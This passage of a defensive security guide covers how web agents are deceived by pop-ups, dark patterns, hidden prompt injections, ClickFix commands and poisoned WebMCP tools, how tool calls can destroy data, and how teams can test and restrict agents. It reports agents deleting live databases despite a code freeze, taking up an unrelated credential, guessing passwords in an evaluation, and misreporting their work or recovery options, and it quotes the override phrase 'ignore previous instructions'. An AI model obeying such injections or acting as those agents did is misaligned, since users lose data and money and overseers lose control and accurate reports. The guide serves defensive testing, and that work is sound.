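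In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave their test agents both a screenshot and the accessibility tree of each page. To click a button, an agent named the button's identifier in the tree.

The table shows where some common kinds of content usually turn up. Extraction programs differ, so a team has to test its own.

| Content | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Raw source |
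|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the HTML | No | No | Yes |
| Text that the style rules switch off | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Text moved off the edge of the screen | No | Usually | Yes |
| Tiny, nearly transparent text | Not legibly | Usually | Yes |
| Text description of an image | No | Usually | Yes |
| Words drawn inside an image | Yes | Only if the site describes them | No |
| True destination of a link | No | Often | Yes |

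An agent that works only from screenshots isn't exposed to most hidden text, but it can't check where a link leads. An agent that reads the page source can check the link, but it also receives comments that no visitor would see. Giving an agent several views of the page lets it notice contradictions between them, but also gives an attacker more places to put instructions.

### False buttons and pop-ups

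In 2024, agents clicked almost any pop-up that seemed related to their task. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) added pop-ups to two existing sets of computer tasks. Each pop-up had a phrase to attract attention, an instruction to click and a label that made it look like a button. The five models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one appeared.

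The most effective phrase was a summary of the user's request, which a real attacker would seldom know. When the researchers guessed the request from the rest of the screen, the rate for one screenshot agent fell from 93% to 54%. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement reduced the rate only to 67%. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups also helped little.

Newer models do better against pop-ups but can still miss less obvious tricks. Shi and colleagues built a test shop with 45 shopping tasks, seven kinds of deception and two safety prompts, which gave 630 runs for each of five models. GPT-5.1 strongly resisted pop-ups and banners. But it consistently failed when the researchers changed the destination of the link it needed next, even though the new address appeared in the accessibility tree. It also failed to notice when they raised the checkout total to 120% of the correct price, and went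 ahead with purchases even when one of the safety prompts told it to check the total and stop if it was wrong.

An agent that overpays has still bought the right product, so a test that measures only completed tasks would count this as a success.

Ordinary businesses use similar tricks on people, which designers call dark patterns, such as a preselected premium delivery option or a false countdown. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) points out that advertisers as well as site owners can create them, so an agent may encounter one on an otherwise honest site.

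In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested dark patterns in 700 web tasks. On the 600 tasks they generated, the patterns steered agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. Without the patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never took the unwanted action, so the patterns caused the failures. The most effective kind put an obstacle in the way of the choice the user wanted.

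Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and models that reason for longer are more susceptible to deceptive patterns. Their main comparison gives only mixed support for this, since the patterns worked 70.8% of the time on GPT-5 and 78.5% on the older GPT-4o. Upgrading the model could therefore make an agent either more or less susceptible.

### Steps presented as required

An agent tries to finish its task, so an attacker can present a harmful action as the next step. Zenity describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's documents, finds hidden instructions that seem relevant, then downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool.

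Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real page of this kind, which the security company found in 2026. The attacker presented the page as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches. The attacker used off-screen text to tell agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, and repeated the claim in JSON-LD, a format for describing a page to search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. If an agent paid in cryptocurrency, the page generated a fake key, which would make the purchase look successful.

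Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it on the page with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler used no real money and set no spending limit. A limit might not have prevented the $3 payment, since most people would set a higher one. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the amounts small to stay within such limits and avoid fraud alerts.

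Zscaler also found an imitation of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The imitation contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official source. When the researchers supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, no model accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. A team can therefore easily reduce this risk by giving its agent the correct addresses of important sites.

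### Commands copied from a page

Criminals use ClickFix to trick people into running a command on their own computers. A website shows visitors a fake error or a test to prove they are human. When a visitor clicks a button, the page copies a command to the clipboard and tells the visitor to open a command window, paste the command and press Enter. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) explains that these attacks can get past automated defences because a person launches the command.

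An agent that operates a whole desktop can make the same mistake. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in May 2025 with an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as he describes in Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix*. The agent clicked a button on his test page, which copied a command to the clipboard. The page then showed a picture of the terminal icon with an instruction to find it. The agent opened the terminal, pasted the command and pressed Return, which downloaded and ran a script from Rehberger's site.

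Each step was an ordinary click or keystroke. A screenshot doesn't show what is on the clipboard, so an agent may paste a command without having seen it. In a simpler version, the page displayed the command and the agent typed it into the terminal.

Claude sometimes refused, but Rehberger found that small changes to the page made refusals rare. He reports that nearly all his variations worked but gives no success rate, and Anthropic has released several newer models since. His demonstration, which PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry on clickbait lists as a case study, therefore shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a current agent.

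Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* describes a variation in which another security company, Guardio, later combined a fake verification page with instructions in an invisible text box. A person would see only the verification test, while the agent would also receive the attacker's instructions.

### Tools that a page offers

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. A shop might provide a checkout tool, for example, so that the agent doesn't have to find the right button. Both the website and the scripts it loads from other companies, such as an advertising network, can add or remove tools while the agent is working. An attacker who compromises one of those scripts can therefore change the tools on an honest site.

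In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested ten variations of this attack on three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They used four tasks: saving a research article, emailing a sales report, buying the contents of a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and the tool sent task data to the researchers' server. The table gives averages for six of the variations.

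| What the malicious script did | Attack success | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one loaded | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a legitimate tool before the agent first used it | 94% | 18% |
| Combined a change to the available tools with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |
| Described the malicious tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
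| Put an instruction in a very long description full of compliance language | 36% | 85% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 81% |

The results vary widely because the attacks depend on the model to different degrees. When the script took over a legitimate tool's name, the agent could find only the malicious version, so even a careful model would call it. The neutral tool gave the agent no reason to use it. Between these extremes, the outcome depended on how the model interpreted the description. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the very long description in all 40 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called the tool in 72% of its runs.

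In a separate test of timing, replacing a tool always worked if the script did so before the agent started and never worked once the agent had fetched the list of tools. Misleading descriptions became less effective as the task progressed. The version that described the tool as a required step succeeded 82% of the time at the beginning and 28% just before the final action.

The four variations missing from the table succeeded between 6% and 39% of the time. Their results are less reliable because Lee and colleagues describe some of them inconsistently. For instance, marking a tool as read-only worked 6% of the time in the main experiment but 87% in a smaller one with a different tool name.

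The low completion rates in the first two rows might also be falsely reassuring. A user would probably notice a failed task, but Lee and colleagues point out that a real attacker could return normal-looking results and let the agent finish.

Two defences reduced attack success to 0% in the five variations where they were tested. One tied each tool name to the website that registered it and rejected tools of the same name from elsewhere. The other limited which data the agent could send to tools from outside companies. The defences didn't make the model any harder to fool. In most attempts it still called the malicious tool, but no data reached the attacker. Lee and colleagues used a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, so real browsers may behave differently.

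### What researchers have found on live websites

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint reported ten live web pages with instructions aimed at AI systems. One page had a request for a secret API key in an HTML comment. A comment on another contained a PayPal link and directions for paying $5,000. A third page had a command, visible to any visitor, to delete what may have been a backup directory. Other attackers tried to collect donations or send visitors to a particular site.

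Sewani describes the $5,000 instruction as a weapon ready for immediate use, but he doesn't report that any agent paid. Some of the other pages look more like jokes or experiments. One had instructions for AI systems to write a poem about corn, and another had instructions to repeat the word "cows". The request for an API key included the word "flag", the term for a hidden answer in hacking games, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also calls several of the examples fairly innocuous.

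Forcepoint found the pages by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This method misses attacks written in ordinary language and turns up articles by security researchers who quote the phrases. The ten pages therefore can't show how common such attacks are.

Other companies have found similar pages. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, identified 22 techniques on live websites. The attackers' goals included unauthorised payments, data destruction and getting an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google published its own evidence in the same week as Forcepoint, based on a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month.

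None of these findings means that an agent obeyed a page or that anyone lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the attacks Zscaler found resulted in financial losses. But the four models that paid did so in Zscaler's sandbox, with no real money, though Zscaler confusingly calls its test results "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams.

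| Evidence | On a live website? | Agent deceived in a test? | Victim identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcepoint's ten pages | Yes | No test reported | No |
| Zscaler's payment page | Yes | 4 of 26 models | No |
| Zscaler's fake DeBank site | Yes | 2 of 26 models | No |
| Rehberger's ClickFix page | No, he built it | Yes, rate not given | No |
| Lee and colleagues' WebMCP attacks | No | 0% to 100%, depending on the attack | No |

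There may still be victims. A user whose agent wasted $3 on a licence might never notice, and researchers who examine a website can't see what other people's agents did there.

### Checking an agent with harmless pages

The first check is which parts of a page reach the agent. The team can build a test page with a different invented word in each place listed in the table of page content, then search the agent's recorded context for those words. If the product doesn't record the context, the team can ask the agent to list every unfamiliar word on the page, though it might leave some out.

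The team then needs pairs of pages that are identical except for one deception. If the agent succeeds on the clean page and fails on the other, the deception is probably responsible. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses this design to test misleading charts, keeping the task and the available actions the same. Useful deceptions to try include:

- a pop-up with a button that leads to a page where the team records visits;
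- a link whose destination doesn't match its label;
- a checkout page with an extra item or a wrong total, connected to a test payment account;
- an error message that demands a small licence fee;
- a button that copies a harmless sentence to the clipboard, followed by instructions to paste it into a terminal.

The team should judge each run by the agent's actions rather than its final reply. In the clipboard test, opening the terminal counts as a failure, even if the agent stops before pasting.

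Each run needs one score for safety and another for completing the task, because an agent that can barely use a website may look safe. In tests reported in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-4B fell for deceptions in only 2% of tasks. But it completed just 6.5% of the tasks, so it may often have failed before the deception could work.

### Restrictions and what they cost

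A warning in the agent's prompt is the easiest defence to add, but it may achieve little, as GPT-5.1's failures at the checkout show. Cuvin and colleagues also found that prompts and guardrail models protected inconsistently against dark patterns.

A second model can check each click before the program carries it out. In *Don't Click That*, this model receives the screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click, and judges whether the click is legitimate, useless or deceptive. During training, the researchers penalised it about ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a good one. They report that the method reduced susceptibility to deception by 53.8%.

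The second model can also block too much. Without it, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell for deceptions in 23.5% of tasks and completed 43.5%. With a small model checking its clicks, it fell for none but completed only 35.5%. A larger checking model let through deceptions in 1.5% of tasks and raised completion to 58%. The researchers tested only fairly small agents, and the method covers clicks but not pasted commands.

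The program around the agent can enforce firmer limits that don't depend on a model recognising the deception, but each limit also rules out some useful work.

The support agent in the earlier example uses an employee's browser profile, which is still logged in to several sites. The company could instead give the agent a new profile with no saved passwords, session cookies or payment cards. A deceptive page could still mislead the agent, but couldn't make it act in the employee's accounts. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes tests in which the security company LayerX got six AI browsers and plugins to send it a user's login credentials.

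With an empty profile, the agent can't check an order in a supplier's portal or renew a subscription. If it needs to do such work, the company can give it a separate account with only the necessary permissions. The agent's computer should also be outside the company's internal network, because some internal sites require no login from anyone on that network.

With **a list of allowed sites**, the program blocks every other address and checks again after each redirect. This would keep the agent away from the fake DeBank site and the fake Python documentation. It would also prevent open-ended research, such as finding a new supplier or looking up an unfamiliar error message. A company that needs such research could give it to a separate agent with no accounts or private data.

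An allowed site can still be dangerous. It may carry advertisements, customer reviews or scripts from other companies, and Rehberger notes that criminals often insert ClickFix lures into trusted sites they have compromised.

An agent that browses the web shouldn't be able to open a terminal or run files it has downloaded. The team can also stop web pages from writing to the clipboard. Microsoft recommends disabling the Run dialog, a Windows box for launching programs, for people who don't need it. Recorded Future (2026) gives similar advice and also suggests restricting PowerShell, the Windows command language. These measures make sense on an agent's computer too, but disabling the Run dialog alone leaves other ways to open a terminal.

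The agent then can't follow an online guide to install software or repair a computer, and the user may have wanted a desktop agent for those tasks. Coding agents often need both web documentation and a shell. They can work on a disposable machine with limited network access, and a person can approve commands before they run. Rehberger warns that even an isolated machine may hold API keys or source code, so the team should remove any secrets the task doesn't require.

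Before money leaves the account, the user should confirm the recipient and amount in a banking app or another window that the website can't alter. These details should come from the transaction itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims. The user could then easily catch the $5,000 payment, and could catch the inflated shopping total if they know roughly what the goods should cost.

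A $3 licence fee is harder to catch because it seems plausible. The program could require a closer check of any new recipient and limit how much the agent can spend in a day. Requiring the user to confirm payments would prevent the agent from buying a ticket while the user is asleep or making hundreds of small payments for a data service, so the user could approve regular recipients in advance, with a cap for each.

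The safest way to limit tools from web pages is to turn them off and have the agent use the site's ordinary buttons and forms, but this is slower and exposes the agent to deceptive buttons again. The program can instead accept tools only from the site's own scripts. This blocks tools from a compromised advertising script, but it also blocks those from honest outside services, such as the payment company that provides a shop's checkout tool.

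## Checking whether tool calls can destroy data

One of the live web pages that Forcepoint found contained a command to delete what may have been a backup directory. To do this kind of damage, an attacker needs only some influence over an agent with a tool that can change data. The aim may be to make a company's systems unavailable, but MITRE notes that attackers can also use the damage as cover for a theft.

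Controls on outgoing traffic don't stop this attack, because no data has to leave the company. The agent sends the command to delete the customer records to the company's own database, which it needs to access to do its job.

### Operations that destroy data

| Operation | Example | Why people may miss it | Possible way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | Removing a folder of "temporary" files | The name sounds harmless | A copy on another machine |
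| Database command | Deleting rows with a condition that happens to match every row | It looks like a typing error | A backup, or the database's log of changes |
| Cloud resource removal | Deleting a storage volume | One call removes everything on it | The provider's grace period, or a backup elsewhere |
| Overwriting | Saving an empty document over a full one | The file still exists under the same name | An earlier version |
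| Bulk edit | Merging "duplicate" customers or clearing a "disused" field | It looks like routine tidying | A backup from before the edit |

Removing an account's permission to delete isn't enough to protect data, because an account that can edit records can still overwrite them or change them in bulk. A bulk edit may go unnoticed for weeks, because the database keeps working and the number of records may hardly change.

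### Destructive instructions that reached users

ATLAS labels the technique "realized", apparently because of the July 2025 compromise of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. PromptRiskDB's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, links the incident to the technique. The attack reached users but destroyed nothing.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the configuration of the extension's build system contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, on 13 July according to MITRE. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which came out four days later. The attacker told 404 Media that they had simply submitted a pull request. AWS doesn't explain how the attacker got the token,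 so the pull request may have been the first step.

The attacker designed the code to start an Amazon Q agent on the user's computer, with every tool allowed and no confirmation requests. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files, then find saved AWS logins and use them to delete cloud resources. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling Q's command-line program.

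Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July, six days after the release. It replaced the token, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Existing copies of 1.84.0 still contained the code, so AWS told users to remove them. The company told Tom's Hardware that the attack had affected no customer resources. Its bulletin gives no figure for installations of the compromised version.

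Only the attacker's mistake prevented damage. A company's approval settings might not have helped, because the attacker's code specified the settings. Narrow permissions would have limited the loss. If the AWS login saved on the computer had been read-only, the agent could have deleted the developer's files but not the company's cloud servers.

In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an agent can follow a hidden instruction to destroy data. According to MITRE, HiddenLayer's researchers hid a prompt injection in a PDF. When a user asked Claude's computer-use agent to work with the file, the agent ran a command to delete everything on the computer. A current model might refuse to run such a command.

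Another destructive instruction reached developers in May 2026 without a break-in. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, considers generative AI unethical. He released a version that printed an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Protestware for coding agents* that the library also printed a control code, which erased the instruction from the developer's terminal but left it in the raw output that a coding agent reads when fixing a failing build. A user discovered the instruction two days after the release, and Nesbitt doesn't report any project losing code.

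Security scanners would probably miss this, because they look for suspicious behaviour such as network calls, and the new code only printed text. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that the incident involved no exploit or stolen credentials either. When a team lists who can write what its agent reads, it should therefore include the developers of any library whose output reaches the agent.

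### What accidents show about permissions

Several agents have destroyed data by accident. These cases don't belong under T0101 because no adversary was involved, but an attacker steering the same agents could have caused the same losses.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports from his posts that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have depended on the agent following instructions, since the agent still had permission to change the database.

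The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin eventually tried it and got his data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly. A team should look up its recovery options in advance instead of relying on the agent that caused the damage to describe them.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database and backups in an accident on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When the agent ran into a problem with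 a credential, it looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file.

PocketOS had created that token to manage its web domains, but the token worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

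Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the accident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API, the interface for other programs, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Neither is a neutral witness, since Crane was still waiting for an answer about his data when he wrote and Abdelwahab was defending Railway's product. But they agree on the main point, that a token created for a minor task could delete the live database.

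Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent did it, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards and may get it wrong. But the episode shows that written rules are a poor safeguard, since the agent went ahead even though Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

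### How much a backup can restore

A backup restores data only as it was when the backup was made. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data.

Suppose the support company backs up its customer database at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and its staff make 300 changes an hour. If an attacker deletes the database at 5:50 p.m., the latest backup is 5 hours and 50 minutes old, so the company loses 1,750 changes. If the deletion came at a random time, the company would lose 900 changes on average, but an attacker can choose to strike just before a backup. Hourly backups would reduce the largest possible loss from 1,800 changes to 300. Some databases also keep a log of every change, which the company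 could use to rebuild the data as it stood just before the deletion.

Now suppose the attacker deletes a few hundred old records on 1 March and nobody notices until 11 March. If the company keeps its backups for 7 days, the oldest one is from 4 March, so none of the 28 backups contains the missing records.

The company would have needed to keep some backups for more than 10 days. Keeping all four daily backups for 90 days would take 90 × 4 = 360 copies. Keeping all four for the first 7 days and one a day for the other 83 would take 28 + 83 = 111 copies.

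The company should restore the old backup to a separate database and copy only the missing records back, because restoring the whole database to 1 March would erase ten days of legitimate work. A bulk edit is harder to reverse than a deletion, since staff may have changed the same records after it, and somebody then has to decide which version is right.

### Keeping backups beyond the agent's reach

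Frequent backups are no use if the agent's credentials can delete them. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. A company should therefore keep a copy that it can restore without its provider's help.

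Version history on the same computer has a similar weakness. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in September 2026, along with the Git history that could have restored them. The developer had no copy elsewhere. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm.

A folder that syncs with an online service may not help either, because the deletion can sync too. The folder works as a backup only if the service keeps deleted files or earlier versions. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes while updating page numbers, but that he recovered them through Dropbox.

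The backup system should have its own account and fetch the data itself, so that the agent's machine needs no credential for the backup store. The agent's account should also be unable to stop the backups, shorten how long they are kept or delete the key that decrypts them. Some storage services offer a lock that prevents anyone, including an administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date. The company has to pay to store the copy until that date, even if it set the lock by mistake.

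### Testing what the agent can destroy

The team's inventory of what each tool can change may be wrong. The team should check it on a copy of the system by making the calls itself with the agent's credentials. Asking the agent to delete something is a weaker test, because an agent that refuses one request may comply with another.

Before starting, the team should confirm that the copy's credentials can't open the live system, for example by trying to read a live record. PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in staging too. The team can then do the following:

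1. Create disposable items of every kind the agent can reach, such as a file, a customer record and a small storage volume.
2. Try to delete, overwrite and bulk-edit them by every available route, including the agent's tools, the command line and the API.
3. Try to delete the backups of those items, and to change how long the backups last.
4. Undo each successful deletion or edit, and record how long it takes.
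5. Search the agent's machine for other credentials, and repeat the test with each one that belongs to the copy.

If the search finds a live credential, the team should check its permissions with the service that issued it instead of using the credential to test them. The team should then remove the credential from the machine.

### Separate tools and staging copies

An agent that mostly reads can have one tool for reading and another for writing, each with its own account. Splitting the tool doesn't protect the data if both tools use the same token. A "read" tool that accepts any database command can delete records unless its account is read-only. With separate accounts, a company can enforce a code freeze by switching off the write account, which is more reliable than telling the agent not to change anything.

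When the agent has to make changes, it can make them in a staging copy first. A reviewer then compares the copy with the original before a separate program applies the changes to the live system. Railway offers a similar feature called staged changes. Staging slows the work down, and the reviewer may still approve a harmful bulk edit that looks reasonable.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a predefined tool if that tool can delete something important.

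### Dry runs

In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would change without changing it. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to delete 40 test accounts, and the agent writes a condition that matches every customer. The dry run reports 50,000 rows instead of 40. The program can then refuse the command or show the employee the number.

The agent shouldn't judge the result of the dry run, since an attacker who controls the agent can make it accept any number of matching records. The program should also save the list of those records and delete only them. Otherwise the agent could use one condition for the dry run and another for the deletion.

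A dry run has to show the true location of the data. In the September accident, the agent was clearing out a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. It followed them into the developer's working files and deleted those too. A list of the true file locations would have revealed the problem, which the folder names alone would not have shown.

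Many shell commands have no dry run. A team can block the agent from deleting files through the shell and give it a dedicated deletion tool with a dry run. Programs that the agent writes may still delete files unless the account they run under lacks permission.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it. The agent's account must not be able to shorten the wait or erase hidden items early.

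The wait has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. If an attacker deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, Railway's 48 hours run out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most office workers return. A wait of seven days would cover the weekend and most public holidays, but the company would have to pay for storage longer and keep personal data that a customer may have asked it to erase.

Soft deletion doesn't protect against overwriting or bulk edits, because nothing goes into the trash. To undo those changes, the system needs to keep earlier versions of each file or record.

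### Limits per call and in total

A limit on how many records one call can change would stop a command that matches the whole database, but not an agent that makes many small calls. Suppose the support company has 50,000 customer records and allows 100 deletions per call. An attacker can have the agent delete every record in 500 calls without breaking the limit. At one call every two seconds, that takes about 17 minutes.

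The company therefore also needs a cumulative limit. If the agent can delete no more than 200 records in any 24 hours, deleting all 50,000 would take 250 days, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. The limit should cover a rolling 24 hours, because a daily count that resets at midnight would let the agent delete 200 records just before midnight and 200 more just after. The program also has to add up deletions across all sessions, tools and agents. Otherwise an attacker could start a new session whenever the old one reached its limit.

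A limit on deletions should also count records that the agent overwrites. Some actions need a ban instead of a limit, because one call can destroy everything. A simple counter would have recorded only one deletion when the PocketOS agent deleted a volume.

Even a good limit lets an attacker destroy 200 records, and those could belong to the company's largest customers. The limit will also block some legitimate work, such as a yearly clean-up. The company can run those jobs under an account that the agent can't use.

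### Restore drills

A company doesn't know whether a backup works until it has restored its data from it. In October 2026, the makers of a Swedish television competition lost the finished edit of a whole season. Their backup system had failed too, so they had to start again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor".

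In a restore drill, the team restores a backup to an empty system, using only what would still be available after an attack. The team can't use the agent's machine, the agent's credentials or any instructions stored in the database. It then counts the records, compares a sample with the live data and checks that the application runs. The team should also restore a single deleted record from an older backup, because recovering one record requires a different procedure from recovering the whole database.

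The team should time the drill from the moment somebody reports the loss, including the time spent finding the right password. If the restoration takes nine hours and customers can manage for only four, the company would need a faster way to restore, or a second copy of the database that is ready to take over. More frequent backups won't solve this problem.

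## Testing an agent and reading the results

A team can make tool calls itself to learn what damage an agent's credentials permit. To find out whether an outsider could get the agent to make those calls, the team has to run the whole agent on ordinary tasks, with attacks planted in the material it reads. An agent that resists every attack may look secure only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, or because the team stopped testing too soon.

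### Building the test

The team starts by picking the attack paths with the worst outcomes from its inventory. For the support agent, these might be a ticket that leads it to delete customer records, a ticket that leads it to email out a password, and a web page that leads it to submit a form in an employee's account.

The harmful action should resemble the agent's normal work, since an unrelated command is easier to recognise as an attack. Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition this way. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text contained an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

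The team then builds a copy of the system with fake credentials, invented customers and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. The copy must have no route to live systems, because an agent may go beyond its task during a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report published with the model) describes an early version that accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation, guessed common passwords and eventually found another way in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls the company placed on evaluations after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when its agents broke into a real company's systems during a hacking test.

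The copy should otherwise look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. Even a customer named "Test Attacker" could spoil the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Before the first run, the team writes down what counts as a successful attack. The definition should refer to the state of the system, such as a missing customer record, a message to an outside address on the mail server, or a decoy password in the log of outgoing web requests. The team needs that log because a theft may leave every file and record unchanged.

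An agent's final reply is poor evidence of what it did. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to bring out dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A team that relied on final replies might conclude that a new model was safer or less safe when only its honesty had changed.

The team runs each task several times without an attack and several times with one, and restores the copy after every run. It checks the recorded context to confirm that the agent read the planted text. If the agent never opened the poisoned ticket, the run doesn't show that it can resist the attack. Anthropic chooses its browser tests so that the agent always views the attack.

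Runs without an attack need the same check for harm. OpenAI gave models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and recorded unintended outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. If the support agent emails data to the wrong person in 3% of clean runs, the same mistake in 4% of attacked runs is weak evidence that the attack works.

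### Three rates to report

The team can summarise the runs with three rates:

- Attack success rate: the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal.
- Task completion without attack: the share of clean runs in which the agent finishes the user's task.
- Task completion under attack: the share of attacked runs in which it finishes the user's task.

Suppose the support agent finishes 90 of 100 tasks in clean runs and 70 of 100 in attacked runs, and the attacker succeeds in 5 of the attacked runs. The attack success rate is 5%, but completion has fallen by 20 percentage points. In at least 15 of the 20 extra failures, a customer would get no proper answer even though the attacker gained nothing.

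An agent can complete the user's task even when the attack succeeds. In the *INFUSE* benchmark, GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate first step and carried them out along with the user's work.

Some researchers combine the rates into one score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, multiply task completion under attack by the share of attacks that fail, and call the result net resilient performance:

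net resilient performance = completion under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

For GPT-5 this gave 0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717) ≈ 0.53, the best score of the ten models tested, although more than a third of the attacks on it succeeded. The formula gives failed tasks and successful attacks equal weight. An agent that finishes half its tasks and resists every attack scores 0.5, and so does one that finishes every task and falls for half the attacks. A company whose agent can delete customer records would much prefer the first agent, so it should keep the task completion and attack success rates separate.

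### When a low rate means a weak agent

Most harmful goals take several correct tool calls. Suppose an attack needs three, and a weak agent gets each one right half the time. Even if the agent always obeys the attacker, the attack succeeds in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of runs. A stronger agent gets each call right 95% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the runs in which it obeys. If it obeys in 15% of runs, the overall attack success rate is about 13%. The two agents look about equally safe by this measure, even though the stronger one resists the attacker in 85% of runs and the weak one never does.

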